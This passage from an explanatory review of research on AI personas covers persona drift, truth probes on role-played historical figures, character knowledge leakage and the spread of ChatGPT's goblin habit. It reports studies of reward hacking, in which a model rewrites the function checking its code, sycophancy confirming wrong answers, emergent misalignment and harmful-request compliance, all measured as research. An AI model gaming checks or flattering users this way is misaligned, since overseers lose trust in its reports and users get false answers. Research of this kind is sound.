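Most of these tests ask a question soon after the persona prompt, but a model acting as a tutor or museum guide may have to stay in role for much longer. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and put each portion before the same test questions, to compare answers from early and late in the conversation.

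The models gradually followed their personas less closely, especially when the user was asking for help with tasks. Their answers to a personality questionnaire shifted from the character's traits towards those of the plain model, which had no persona. Their answers to general requests were at first worse than the plain model's, but in the interviews they improved until the two were about equal. Every dialogue fitted easily in the context window, so the models still had the persona prompt when they stopped following it closely.

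A test with one question therefore measures the persona near its strongest. If an expert or historical persona lowers recall at the start of a conversation, the loss may shrink later, and an answer that a character withheld in the first round may appear in the fiftieth. This is an inference, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured response quality, not factual recall, and used fictional characters instead of experts. Measuring recall throughout a long conversation would give another test of the competition hypothesis, which predicts that accuracy should recover as the persona fades.

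An experimenter could ask for the same facts at the start of a conversation, after ten rounds and after fifty. The test would need equally long conversations without a persona for comparison, because length alone can make answers worse. In the dialogues about tasks, answers from the model without a persona also got worse in the later rounds. The early rounds matter most for most users, since conversations of more than 100 rounds are extremely rare.

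### Equal scores with different mistakes

Average accuracy can also stay about the same while a model gets different questions right. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, see an ordinary doctor or go to an emergency department. Giving the models the persona of an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on routine ones, so the changes largely cancelled out across all cases. The same pattern would appear if the persona made the models send more patients to the emergency department but didn't change what medical knowledge they could recall.

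The same thing can happen within a single subject. Suppose the plain assistant and Clio each answer ten questions about pop music:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 70% |
| Clio | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | 70% |

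Clio and the plain assistant have the same average accuracy, but a developer who had checked the plain assistant's answers would be wrong to rely on Clio for questions 1 to 3.

Item-level agreement is the share of questions on which two personas are both right or both wrong. Here it is 40 per cent (4 out of 10), the lowest value possible when both score 70 per cent. They would agree about 58 per cent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and every time if they missed the same questions. A stricter version counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are identical.

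McNemar's test, a standard paired test that Abdullahi and colleagues used, does not measure how many results changed between conditions. It compares the number of questions answered correctly only under one condition with the number answered correctly only under the other. In the example, both numbers are three, so the test would find no difference even though six of the ten results changed.

A model's answers vary by chance, so low agreement between two personas doesn't by itself show that the persona changed the answers. The baseline is how often each persona gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) includes repeated runs in its definition of a consistent persona, although it studied tasks such as essays and survey answers. If Clio agrees with the plain assistant on 80 per cent of questions,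 and each gives the same answer again on 81 per cent, the persona has changed very little. If each gives the same answer again on 98 per cent, the persona has a large effect.

A little algebra shows what this comparison measures. Suppose that the plain assistant answers a question correctly with probability *p* and Clio with probability *q*, and that the runs are independent. Then:

- the plain assistant agrees with itself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²
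- Clio agrees with herself with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)²
- they agree with each other with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The average of the first two lines minus the third is (*p* − *q*)². For a question with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, this gap is 0.16. The average gap over all the questions is zero only if the persona doesn't change the chance of a right answer on any of them. Gains on some questions can't cancel losses on others, because the differences are squared.

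Repeating the same prompt is less useful if the model always picks the most likely word, or if the experimenter reads the probabilities of the answer letters, as Hu and colleagues did. The results will be almost identical each time, and the effect of any change in wording may look like an effect of the persona. A better baseline is a trivial rewording, such as "You work as a museum guide" in place of "You are a museum guide".

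When Zheng and colleagues chose the most successful of the 162 roles separately for each question, accuracy rose significantly, so the roles must not all have missed the same questions. But 162 attempts would raise accuracy even if the roles had no effect. A model guessing at random among four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Methods for predicting the best role in advance did little better than picking one at random, which suggests that much of the apparent gain was luck. To measure how much, the researchers would have needed a baseline in which they ran the plain prompt 162 times, with trivial rewordings, and chose the best answer to each question in the same way.

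## Historical characters: what the model says and what it represents as true

Unlike playing an expert, playing someone from the past gives a model a reason to withhold information. For example, a model faithfully playing Charles Darwin in 1882 would say, if asked about DNA, that he has never heard of it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) start from this example and ask whether playing a character changes only what the model says or also what it represents as true.

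The model denied knowing about DNA because the system prompt listed it among the things Darwin didn't know and told the model never to break character. This feigned ignorance doesn't show whether the role made the fact harder to retrieve. The prompt also made pretending easy, because the model only had to match a word in the question to a word in its instructions.

Penicillin would be a better test, because the prompt doesn't mention it. To deny knowing about penicillin while still discussing quinine, the model has to place penicillin after 1882 and quinine before. Such a selective denial would therefore be some evidence that the model had retrieved something about penicillin.

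Characters from the past also believe things now known to be false. When it plays Darwin, the model says that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of his time thought filled all of space. Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to know whether the model still represents this claim as false while playing someone who believes it.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads from a model's hidden states whether the model represents a statement as true. To train one, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the plain model 800 true and 800 false factual statements and recorded its hidden state at the last token of each. They then fitted a formula that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a coefficient and adds up the results:

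*s* = *c*₁*h*₁ + *c*₂*h*₂ + ... + *b*

The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. It does not change the language model's weights. The researchers can then score a new statement by giving it to the model and applying the same formula to the model's hidden state.

Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so for the main comparisons Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them. If *F* is the average score of false statements and *T* the average score of true ones, then

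truth score = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

An average false statement gets 0 and an average true one gets 1. If *F* were −3 and *T* were 5, a statement with a raw score of −1 would have a truth score of 0.25.

### Two kinds of false claim

For each character, a language model wrote sets of 120 statements that differed in whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. These are examples for Darwin:

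| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false claim in the top row. A persona changes the text before a statement, which alone can move every score up or down. In one set of measurements, even simple truths scored lower once the model had taken on a character. A change in the score for the aether claim would therefore mean little by itself. The claim about the Sun is also false, but Darwin had no reason to believe it, so the change in its score shows how far scores move for reasons unrelated to his beliefs. Subtracting that change from the change for the aether claim removes the general shift, much as the formula for the context effect removes general differences between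 personas.

The aether claim should move closer to the Sun claim if role-play changes what the model represents as true, but the gap between them should stay the same if role-play changes only the model's words.

### Four ways to produce a character

The researchers used fifteen characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, as well as invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. They ran the main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated them on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

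The researchers produced characters in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt. The second was to put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context window without naming the person, the method that had earlier made a model identify itself as Hitler. The third was to fine-tune models on 300 replies that another model had written in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, is more intensive. It trains the model to prefer a character's answers to its own usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character.

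Llama identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on replies. With 32 biographical examples, it did so only 50 per cent of the time, because it recognised famous people but often missed obscure ones. A small change in truth scores with the biographical examples could therefore mean that the model had not taken on the role.

For comparison, the researchers also tested versions of Llama, Qwen 3 8B and a third model, Qwen 2.5 14B, that had been fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers tested these models on other false claims, such as denials of well-documented atrocities.

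### Truth scores and challenged claims

After fine-tuning on a character's replies, Llama's average truth score for false claims the character believed, like the one about the aether, was 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. True claims that the character would also have accepted averaged 0.86. On Qwen 3 8B, the score for the mistaken beliefs rose by 0.04 to 0.36. These beliefs' scores rose slightly relative to those of false claims the characters would have rejected, but not to the level of true statements.

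Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models stood by false claims. They wrote a claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. In an example they published separately, Darwin answers "I confess I am no physicist" and withdraws what he said about the aether, still in his Victorian manner. A model trained on harmful advice mostly repeated its claim. In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

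These are the results for Llama:

| Fine-tuned on | Rise in truth score | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's replies | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The Qwen 3 8B model trained on a character's replies defended 17 per cent of its false claims, and the one trained on harmful advice defended 43 per cent.

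The amount of training does not explain the difference. Models trained to play Ada Lovelace, with the same settings and number of examples as the harmful-advice models, defended at most 10 per cent of her false beliefs, while the corresponding harmful-advice models defended 33 to 49 per cent of theirs.

Some of the numbers in the table are not strictly comparable. The 0.28 covers only claims about historical atrocities, while the 56 per cent covers thirteen kinds of claim. Elsewhere in the paper, the 0.12 is described as how much more accepted falsehoods gained than rejected ones, whereas the other rows show a simple rise.

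Defending a claim is also weak evidence of believing it. The harmful-advice models often defended false statements in every category, including ordinary ones such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". Llama's truth scores for such ordinary statements had barely moved, so its defence of them had little to do with what the probe detected. The same model was not simply standing by whatever it had said, though, because it defended its false claims more often than true ones (56 against 35 per cent).

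Withdrawing a claim also does not show that a character's belief was only an act. Darwin's prompt described him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, and a modest naturalist might well give way on a question of physics. But modesty cannot easily explain why the role-play models defended 65 per cent of the true claims their characters accepted and 14 per cent of the false ones. A perfect actor would defend both about equally, since Darwin could not tell which of his beliefs would turn out to be true. The most likely reason for the difference is that the model's modern knowledge was affecting what its characters said.

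### What else the probe could be measuring

A probe learns whatever pattern best separates its training examples, and that pattern might not be truth. It could be familiarity or plausibility, since true sentences tend to be more familiar and plausible than false ones. If role-play training raised Llama's score for the characters' false beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43, the score was about 0.38 before that training, well above that of the average false statement. Serious books once stated many of these beliefs as fact, so the probe may be responding partly to how plausible a sentence sounds.

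Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. They made several checks, and the results are mixed.

The truth probe was not just detecting what the character would endorse. The researchers tested this by training a second probe to separate false claims the character would accept from false claims he would reject. This probe was right 95 per cent of the time, but the direction it used was almost unrelated to the truth probe's (their cosine similarity was −0.003, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

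Training the models could also have stopped the probe from working. To check, the researchers trained new probes on the role-play models, and these were nearly identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. The similarity was only 0.58 for the harmful-advice version of Llama, so they also trained a separate probe for each harmful-advice model. The original probe showed a rise at least as large as the new probes did.

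Another check replaced the biographical examples with other text. On Llama, the right character's biography raised accepted falsehoods by 0.88 relative to rejected ones on the probe's raw scale. Neutral encyclopedia facts produced a gain of about 0.35, and biographical facts about the other characters produced 0.67, about three-quarters as much as the right biography. Most of the gain on Llama therefore depended little on which person the text described. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right biography produced a gain.

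The Llama figures have a further problem. The researchers trained the probe on plain text, then tested it on statements inside a conversation. At layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. The paper's main results come from layer 56. The 0.88 figure, however, comes from layer 30, where it is unclear what the probe was measuring.

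The evidence suggests that prompts and ordinary fine-tuning made Llama speak as Darwin without making the probe score his mistaken beliefs like true statements. This does not establish that the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense, and Sturgeon and colleagues say they use "belief" only as shorthand.

### Representing a fact and being able to produce it

Even a perfect truth probe would not measure recall, because the researchers gave the model each statement in full and read its hidden state at the end. This is more like a recognition test. A model playing Darwin might represent "DNA carries hereditary information" as true when given the sentence, but still be unable to produce the word "DNA" when asked what carries heredity.

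The paper does not test this possibility. Its other tests also supply the claim first, then check whether the model defends it or reasons from it. They show whether modern knowledge can influence a character's answers once the subject has come up, but not whether the character could recall a fact from a question alone.

A recall test would need questions about things the character ought to know. Suppose the model answers obscure questions about barnacles that any naturalist of 1882 could have answered, both with and without the persona of Darwin. Darwin would have no reason to hide these facts, so if the model gets fewer right as Darwin, the role has probably made them harder to retrieve. If it does equally well as Darwin and fails only on later discoveries, it is probably withholding those. Asking the model to step out of character would not show whether it had been withholding a fact or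 unable to retrieve it, because the change of role might itself make the fact easier to retrieve. It is similarly hard to tell withholding from failed recall in people who report amnesia between identities.

Open Character Training may change what a model represents as true as well as what it says. On Llama, it lowered the truth scores of modern facts that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, relative to truths they accepted. The trained model also denied true modern claims 37.5 percentage points more often than the model without this training. But the drop in truth scores appeared only with a newly trained probe, not with the original one. The model may also have denied the claims because it was still acting. These results are a reason to run a recall test on such models, but they don't yet show that the models have lost access to modern facts.

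### Characters that know too much

Role-play can also fail in the opposite way, when the model recalls information accurately but gives it to a character who could not have known it. The mill owner might explain, for example, that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

In a set of tests called Personascope, Berczi, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. After the character answered a question about the programming language Python, they asked whether there were any limits on what he knew about Python after 1991. One version of the model, fine-tuned on the character, stayed in role and insisted that he must have mastered the language on his travels, inventing a story to explain his knowledge rather than feigning ignorance.

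The researchers describe this as work in progress, and only one of their many combinations of model, character and method behaved this way consistently enough to get its own category. The wording of the questions also had a large effect, with Voldemort justifying himself in 94 per cent of replies to leading questions but 55 per cent of replies to open ones.

It takes more than a character's name to decide what he should know. A developer has to specify the limits and say what the model should do when a question goes beyond them. He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, propose three possible rules. One of their examples is a character who never studied medicine and whom a user asks about coronary bypass surgery:

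| Rule | What the character may draw on | A correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | Only what its recorded history includes | It doesn't know about the operation |
| Provenance separated | The model's general knowledge too, if the reply marks it as not the character's own | It never studied cardiology, but as a general assistant it can explain |
| General allowed | General knowledge without any such label | It explains the operation, but does not claim to have learned it at medical school |

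Under all three rules, the character may not invent a past. It should remember what happened to it, which He and Yu call appropriate knowledge, and should not claim to remember or have learned anything else, which they call appropriate ignorance.

The test uses pairs of life histories that share the same public description. For example, two versions of a character called Mara are both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana. One built robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other lived in Kyoto for three years. The tester asks where Mara found the best matcha when she lived in Japan. A model that has only the shared description may invent a tea shop, which would be false for the first Mara and a guess for the second.

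The description alone is provably not enough. Both Maras have the same description, so the model is equally likely to give any particular reply for either one. Let *p* be the probability of a reply that is valid for the first Mara and *q* the probability of one that is valid for the second. If no reply is valid for both, *p* + *q* can't exceed 1, so the average probability of a valid reply, (*p* + *q*)/2, can't exceed one half. With *m* different histories behind the same description, and no reply valid for more than one of them, the limit is 1/*m*.

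He and Yu plan to use 25 such pairs and about 10,000 questions, but have so far published only a pilot with two pairs. When given only the description, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0 per cent on questions that distinguish the two lives. They scored between 87.5 and 100 per cent in set-ups that gave them information from the character's history. The score of 0 is weak evidence of a failing, because the fact needed was in neither the weights nor the context window, and a model that sensibly said it didn't know would also fail the question. The pilot shows that models can use a life history when they have one, but it provides little evidence about whether they can keep their general knowledge out of a character's answers.

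### Avoiding spoilers

In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models keep to a character's knowledge. They asked models playing characters from ten English and six Chinese novels about things the characters don't know, such as later events in the plot. A language model, with its scores adjusted to match human ratings, gave each reply two scores out of 10. The leakage score is high if the reply avoids a forbidden answer. The handling score is high if the character responds sensibly, for example by admitting uncertainty or guessing cautiously, instead of confidently making something up.

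The researchers compared an ordinary character description with a structured one, which recorded the period each part of the character's knowledge belonged to and told the model to stay within it. These are the scores for the English novels:

| Model | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, structured | Handling, ordinary | Handling, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.46 | 8.65 | 6.20 | 6.54 |
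| Qwen3-4B | 8.79 | 8.85 | 6.55 | 6.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.85 | 8.88 | 6.63 | 6.92 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 8.78 | 8.83 | 6.49 | 6.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.78 | 8.87 | 6.50 | 6.93 |

The models rarely revealed the forbidden answer, but they were noticeably worse at giving a suitable reply instead. The structured description helped a little with both in English. In Chinese, it lowered Qwen3-8B's handling score from 7.36 to 7.07, so the benefit is not reliable.

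The smallest model avoided leaks almost as well as models more than ten times its size, but this may be because it had never stored the novels' plots and so had nothing to leak. To test whether a model withholds information it has stored, an experimenter would first have to ask it about each later event without a persona and keep only the questions it answers correctly.

### When a missing answer is correct

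If a user has asked for a character with limited knowledge, the model should give different answers in and out of character. Scores for consistent recall then become misleading. Suppose the plain assistant can answer 100 questions, 60 of them about things a mill owner could have known in 1880 and 40 about later events. Three versions of the mill owner might do as follows:

| Invented example | Earlier facts answered | Later facts answered | Total |
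|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful portrayal | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% |
| Leaky portrayal | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Portrayal with poor recall | 45 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 60% |

The leaky mill owner agrees with the plain assistant on every question, yet is a poor portrayal. The faithful portrayal and the one with poor recall have the same total, but only the one with poor recall failed to answer questions it should have answered. A tester therefore has to score the two groups of questions separately and count silence as correct in the second group.

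Whether a character should know something depends on the character and on what the user wants. Clio is a present-day museum guide, so she should know about Oasis. An assistant called Qwen with a stated knowledge cutoff is a less clear case, which is one reason the few refusals in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* were hard to interpret.

What the user wants can also change partway through a conversation. A student interviewing a mill owner from 1880 for a history lesson doesn't want to hear about modern medicine, but they need current medical advice if they mention that they have just breathed in fumes from a cleaning product. The model could then reply in its own voice, as the rule of separated provenance allows, and return to the role afterwards.

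## A habit trained under one personality that appeared under others

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be playful under one personality setting, and ChatGPT began mentioning goblins to users who had never chosen that setting. This is the opposite of the concern discussed so far, that information learned in one setting might be missing in another.

Mentioning goblins is a stylistic habit rather than a fact, but the case is still useful because OpenAI rewarded the habit under one persona's system prompt and then measured it without that prompt.

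### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

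This did not seem alarming, but the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples from users, including the remark that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

ChatGPT let users choose a personality. The system prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful, wise and enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. On average, they had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

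The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system gives each of a model's answers a reward and training makes the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely. One reward was for sounding suitably nerdy. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, and found that this reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked.

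OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

That is compatible with the 66.7 per cent. Suppose training raised the share of responses with a goblin from 1 to 5 per cent under the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent without it. (These figures are invented, as OpenAI did not publish the real ones.) The habit would have spread, since both rates rose fivefold, but goblins would still be a hundred times as common under the Nerdy prompt, and most people would rarely see one.

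### Two ways for a habit to spread

The habit of mentioning goblins could have spread directly during training. All of ChatGPT's personalities can run on the same weights, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt may also make it more likely after other prompts. OpenAI's measurements during training are evidence of this.

The habit could also have spread through training on the model's own answers. Developers often fine-tune models on answers written by a model. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training reinforces the habit, possibly without the Nerdy prompt. The newly trained model then mentions goblins more often, and its answers may go into later training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons,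 though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Only direct spread shows that a habit learned under one persona carried over to another. If the reused answers did not include the Nerdy prompt, the model learned the habit in both contexts, like a diver who hears the same word list on land and under water.

It is hard to tell how much each route contributed. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The reuse of old answers could explain the increase, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have received the faulty reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It would have to make these changes one at a time and compare the resulting models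 to measure the effect of each route.

In the meantime, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An instruction like this can hide a habit, but it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

### Measuring how far a habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) experimented with small open models to learn why some habits trained under a system prompt spread to other prompts while others do not. The goblins were one of their four test cases.

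They propose that the default persona influences a model's behaviour under every other persona. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training would change the part of the model that all personas share, and the habit would spread. Training under a very different persona would mostly change something specific to that persona, so the habit would stay there.

A preliminary experiment gave them some reason to think so. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt during the training. It then accepted 26.2 per cent of such requests even when a system prompt told it to refuse, compared with none before the training.

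For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins
- keeping mathematical reasoning short
- sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum
- reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem

They taught each of the four behaviours under 15 system prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and personas such as a secretary, an angel and a homunculus made by alchemy. They then tested each model under its own training prompt and under the others.

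They measured the spread by narrowness:

narrowness = *B*(training prompt) − average of *B*(other prompts)

Here *B* is the percentage of answers that show the behaviour under a given prompt. The average leaves out any prompt that asks for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 60 per cent of answers under its training prompt and in 10 per cent under the others, its narrowness is 50 points.

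A narrowness of zero can mean that the habit appears everywhere or that the model never learned it, so readers need to look at the two rates together. Unlike the context-effect formula, narrowness also does not remove general differences between prompts. For example, a terse detective may mention few goblins only because he writes short answers. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem.

### Distance from the default persona

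To measure how close a prompt's persona was to the default, Zhao and colleagues put the prompt in front of 10,000 passages from the web and recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each input. The average of these hidden states, a list of numbers called a persona vector, represents the prompt. They made another vector without a system prompt to represent the default persona, and compared the two:

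distance = 1 − cos(*θ*)

where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues averaged it over nine of the model's middle layers and measured it before teaching the behaviour. The opening line of the Nerdy prompt was at a distance of 0.022, an angle of about 12 degrees.

This builds on the work of Lu and colleagues, who looked for the main way a model's hidden states differed across 275 roles. In all three models they studied, the main difference was between fantastical characters, such as a ghost or a bard, and professional ones, such as a consultant or a reviewer. The default persona was almost at the professional end. They defined the assistant axis as the default persona's average hidden state minus the average for all the roles the model fully played. When they pushed a model's hidden states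 away from the assistant end, the model more readily took on other identities.

The assistant axis measures difference in one direction, while the distance used by Zhao and colleagues counts difference in any direction. Either measure would probably put Clio, the museum guide, closer to the default persona than the mill owner is. This is a guess based on similar roles.

In the experiment, habits taught under more distant prompts were narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A correlation of 1 would mean that narrowness rose in a perfect straight line with distance, and 0 would mean no such trend. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen3-4B and a third in Llama-3.1-8B. The abstract reports a correlation between narrowness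 and similarity to the default persona, but in the results narrowness increases with distance from that persona.

When Zhao and colleagues compared only the rank order of the prompts, the correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may have raised the main figures. They recommend using distance to judge which prompts will confine a habit more, not to predict how far a given habit will spread.

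The correlation could also arise because distant prompts tend to be unusual, and a model may easily learn a rule such as "mention goblins when the prompt contains the word *homunculus*". An additional experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides some evidence against this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give risky financial advice after one of four system prompts, then counted harmful answers to questions on other subjects. With "You are a homunculus", the rate was 67.0 per cent under the training prompt and 27.7 per cent under others. With an arbitrary session number, the rates were 57.1 and 48.8 per cent. The session number was just as distinctive as the homunculus but confined the behaviour much less, as expected if a different persona matters more than unusual text. However, the experiment compared only four prompts.

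### Where a model stores the cue for a habit

Zhao and colleagues also used activation patching, the method that restored the fictional capitals, to find which part of the input a habit depended on. They replaced a fine-tuned model's hidden states in one layer with those of the untrained model reading the same text. If this weakened the habit, the replaced hidden states had helped produce it.

They did this both at the beginning of the input, which includes the system prompt, and at the short header that marks the start of the assistant's reply. The header is the same under every persona.

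When the goblin habit was narrow, replacing the hidden states at the system prompt greatly reduced it, while replacing those at the header had little effect. The opposite was true of the model trained as "a helpful assistant", in which the habit had spread widely. For reward hacking, replacing the hidden states at the header had the larger effect in most of the models. In the one trained as a helpful assistant, doing so in a single layer cut reward hacking from 72 to 46 per cent.

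A narrow habit therefore seems to depend on the model having just read its training prompt, while a broad habit seems to depend on something present in every conversation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the header carries the influence of the default persona. It could also carry a more general signal to start answering, unconnected to any persona. Jang and colleagues found that the words just before an answer most influenced whether a model could recall a capital, and in a chatbot those words are the header. If recalling facts also depends mostly on the header, changing the persona may do little harm to recall.

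### Making a habit spread more or less

A correlation cannot show that distance causes narrowness, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change the spread. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-4B in two stages. Stage one taught a behaviour without a system prompt, and stage two taught the same or another behaviour under a persona prompt. These are the goblin rates, averaged over three persona prompts:

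| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 40.2% | 46.4% | −6.2 |
| Stage two only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 63.4 |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% | 4.8 |

Without stage one, the model mentioned goblins in 63.8 per cent of answers under the persona prompt and 0.4 per cent under other prompts, so narrowness, the difference between the two rates, was 63.4 points. With both stages, the rates were 72.8 and 68.0 per cent, and narrowness was 4.8 points.

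Much of this change is unsurprising, because stage one had already taught the model to mention goblins in 46.4 per cent of answers under other prompts. But stage two raised that figure by another 21.6 points, although stage two alone had barely changed it. The earlier training had made the effect of the later training spread more to other prompts.

Teaching two different behaviours is a better test because stage one then cannot directly teach the habit that the researchers measure. After goblin training in stage one, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The goblin training also moved the persona prompts closer to the default.

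In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to respond under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt as it would have without any system prompt. This reduced the persona's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the behaviours under this prompt, the narrowness of reward hacking was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, and that of sycophancy was 5.6 instead of 26.0. The goblin habit stayed quite narrow, at 51.3 points instead of 61.9, so distance by this measure cannot be the whole explanation.

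Extra training of any kind may also have caused some of the effect. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained one unrelated persona to write like another. The Nerdy line's distance from the default stayed almost the same, at 0.0211, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points. Reward hacking became narrower, at 26.0 points.

The strongest evidence comes from an attempt to stop a habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues trained models under "You are a helpful assistant" and added a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour without a system prompt:

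total penalty = error on the training examples + change in the default persona

The second term compares the probabilities that the original and new models give to each possible next word when there is no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues call the method persona-preserving regularization. With ordinary training, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 39.4 per cent under other prompts, so narrowness, the difference between the two rates, was 16.6 points. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0 and 4.5 per cent, and narrowness was 56.5 points.

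The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but goblins also became rare, on average, under prompts it did not cover, such as those for a detective and a merchant. This is what one would expect if those personas share something with the default one. Mixing the original model's answers into the training data worked about as well.

The method also worked with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced OpenAI's goblins. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B coding problems on which it could cheat by replacing the function that checked its work. After ordinary training, it cheated on 42 to 55 per cent of the problems, depending on the system prompt, and on 54 per cent even when the prompt told it not to. After training with the penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2 per cent under any of the four prompts, including the one used in training. The penalty seems to have kept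 the model from learning to cheat at all, rather than confining the habit to one prompt.

These models have 4 and 8 billion weights, and nobody has published a similar test on a model as large as the one behind ChatGPT. The experiments also used fixed system prompts, so Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance predicts spread when a persona develops gradually during a conversation.

### Differences between habits

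How much a habit spreads to other prompts depends on the habit as well as the persona prompt. With stage two alone and the same three persona prompts, the rate under other prompts was 0.4 per cent for goblins, 46.1 per cent for sycophancy and 27.0 per cent for reward hacking. Some of the sycophancy and reward hacking may have been present before training, since an untrained model is unlikely to mention goblins but may already agree with wrong answers.

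In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when they changed the subject of conversation instead of the system prompt. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and tested them on others. Sycophancy spread almost completely to the other subjects, while unsafe advice spread less. For example, a model that flattered users about the law flattered them roughly as often about money.

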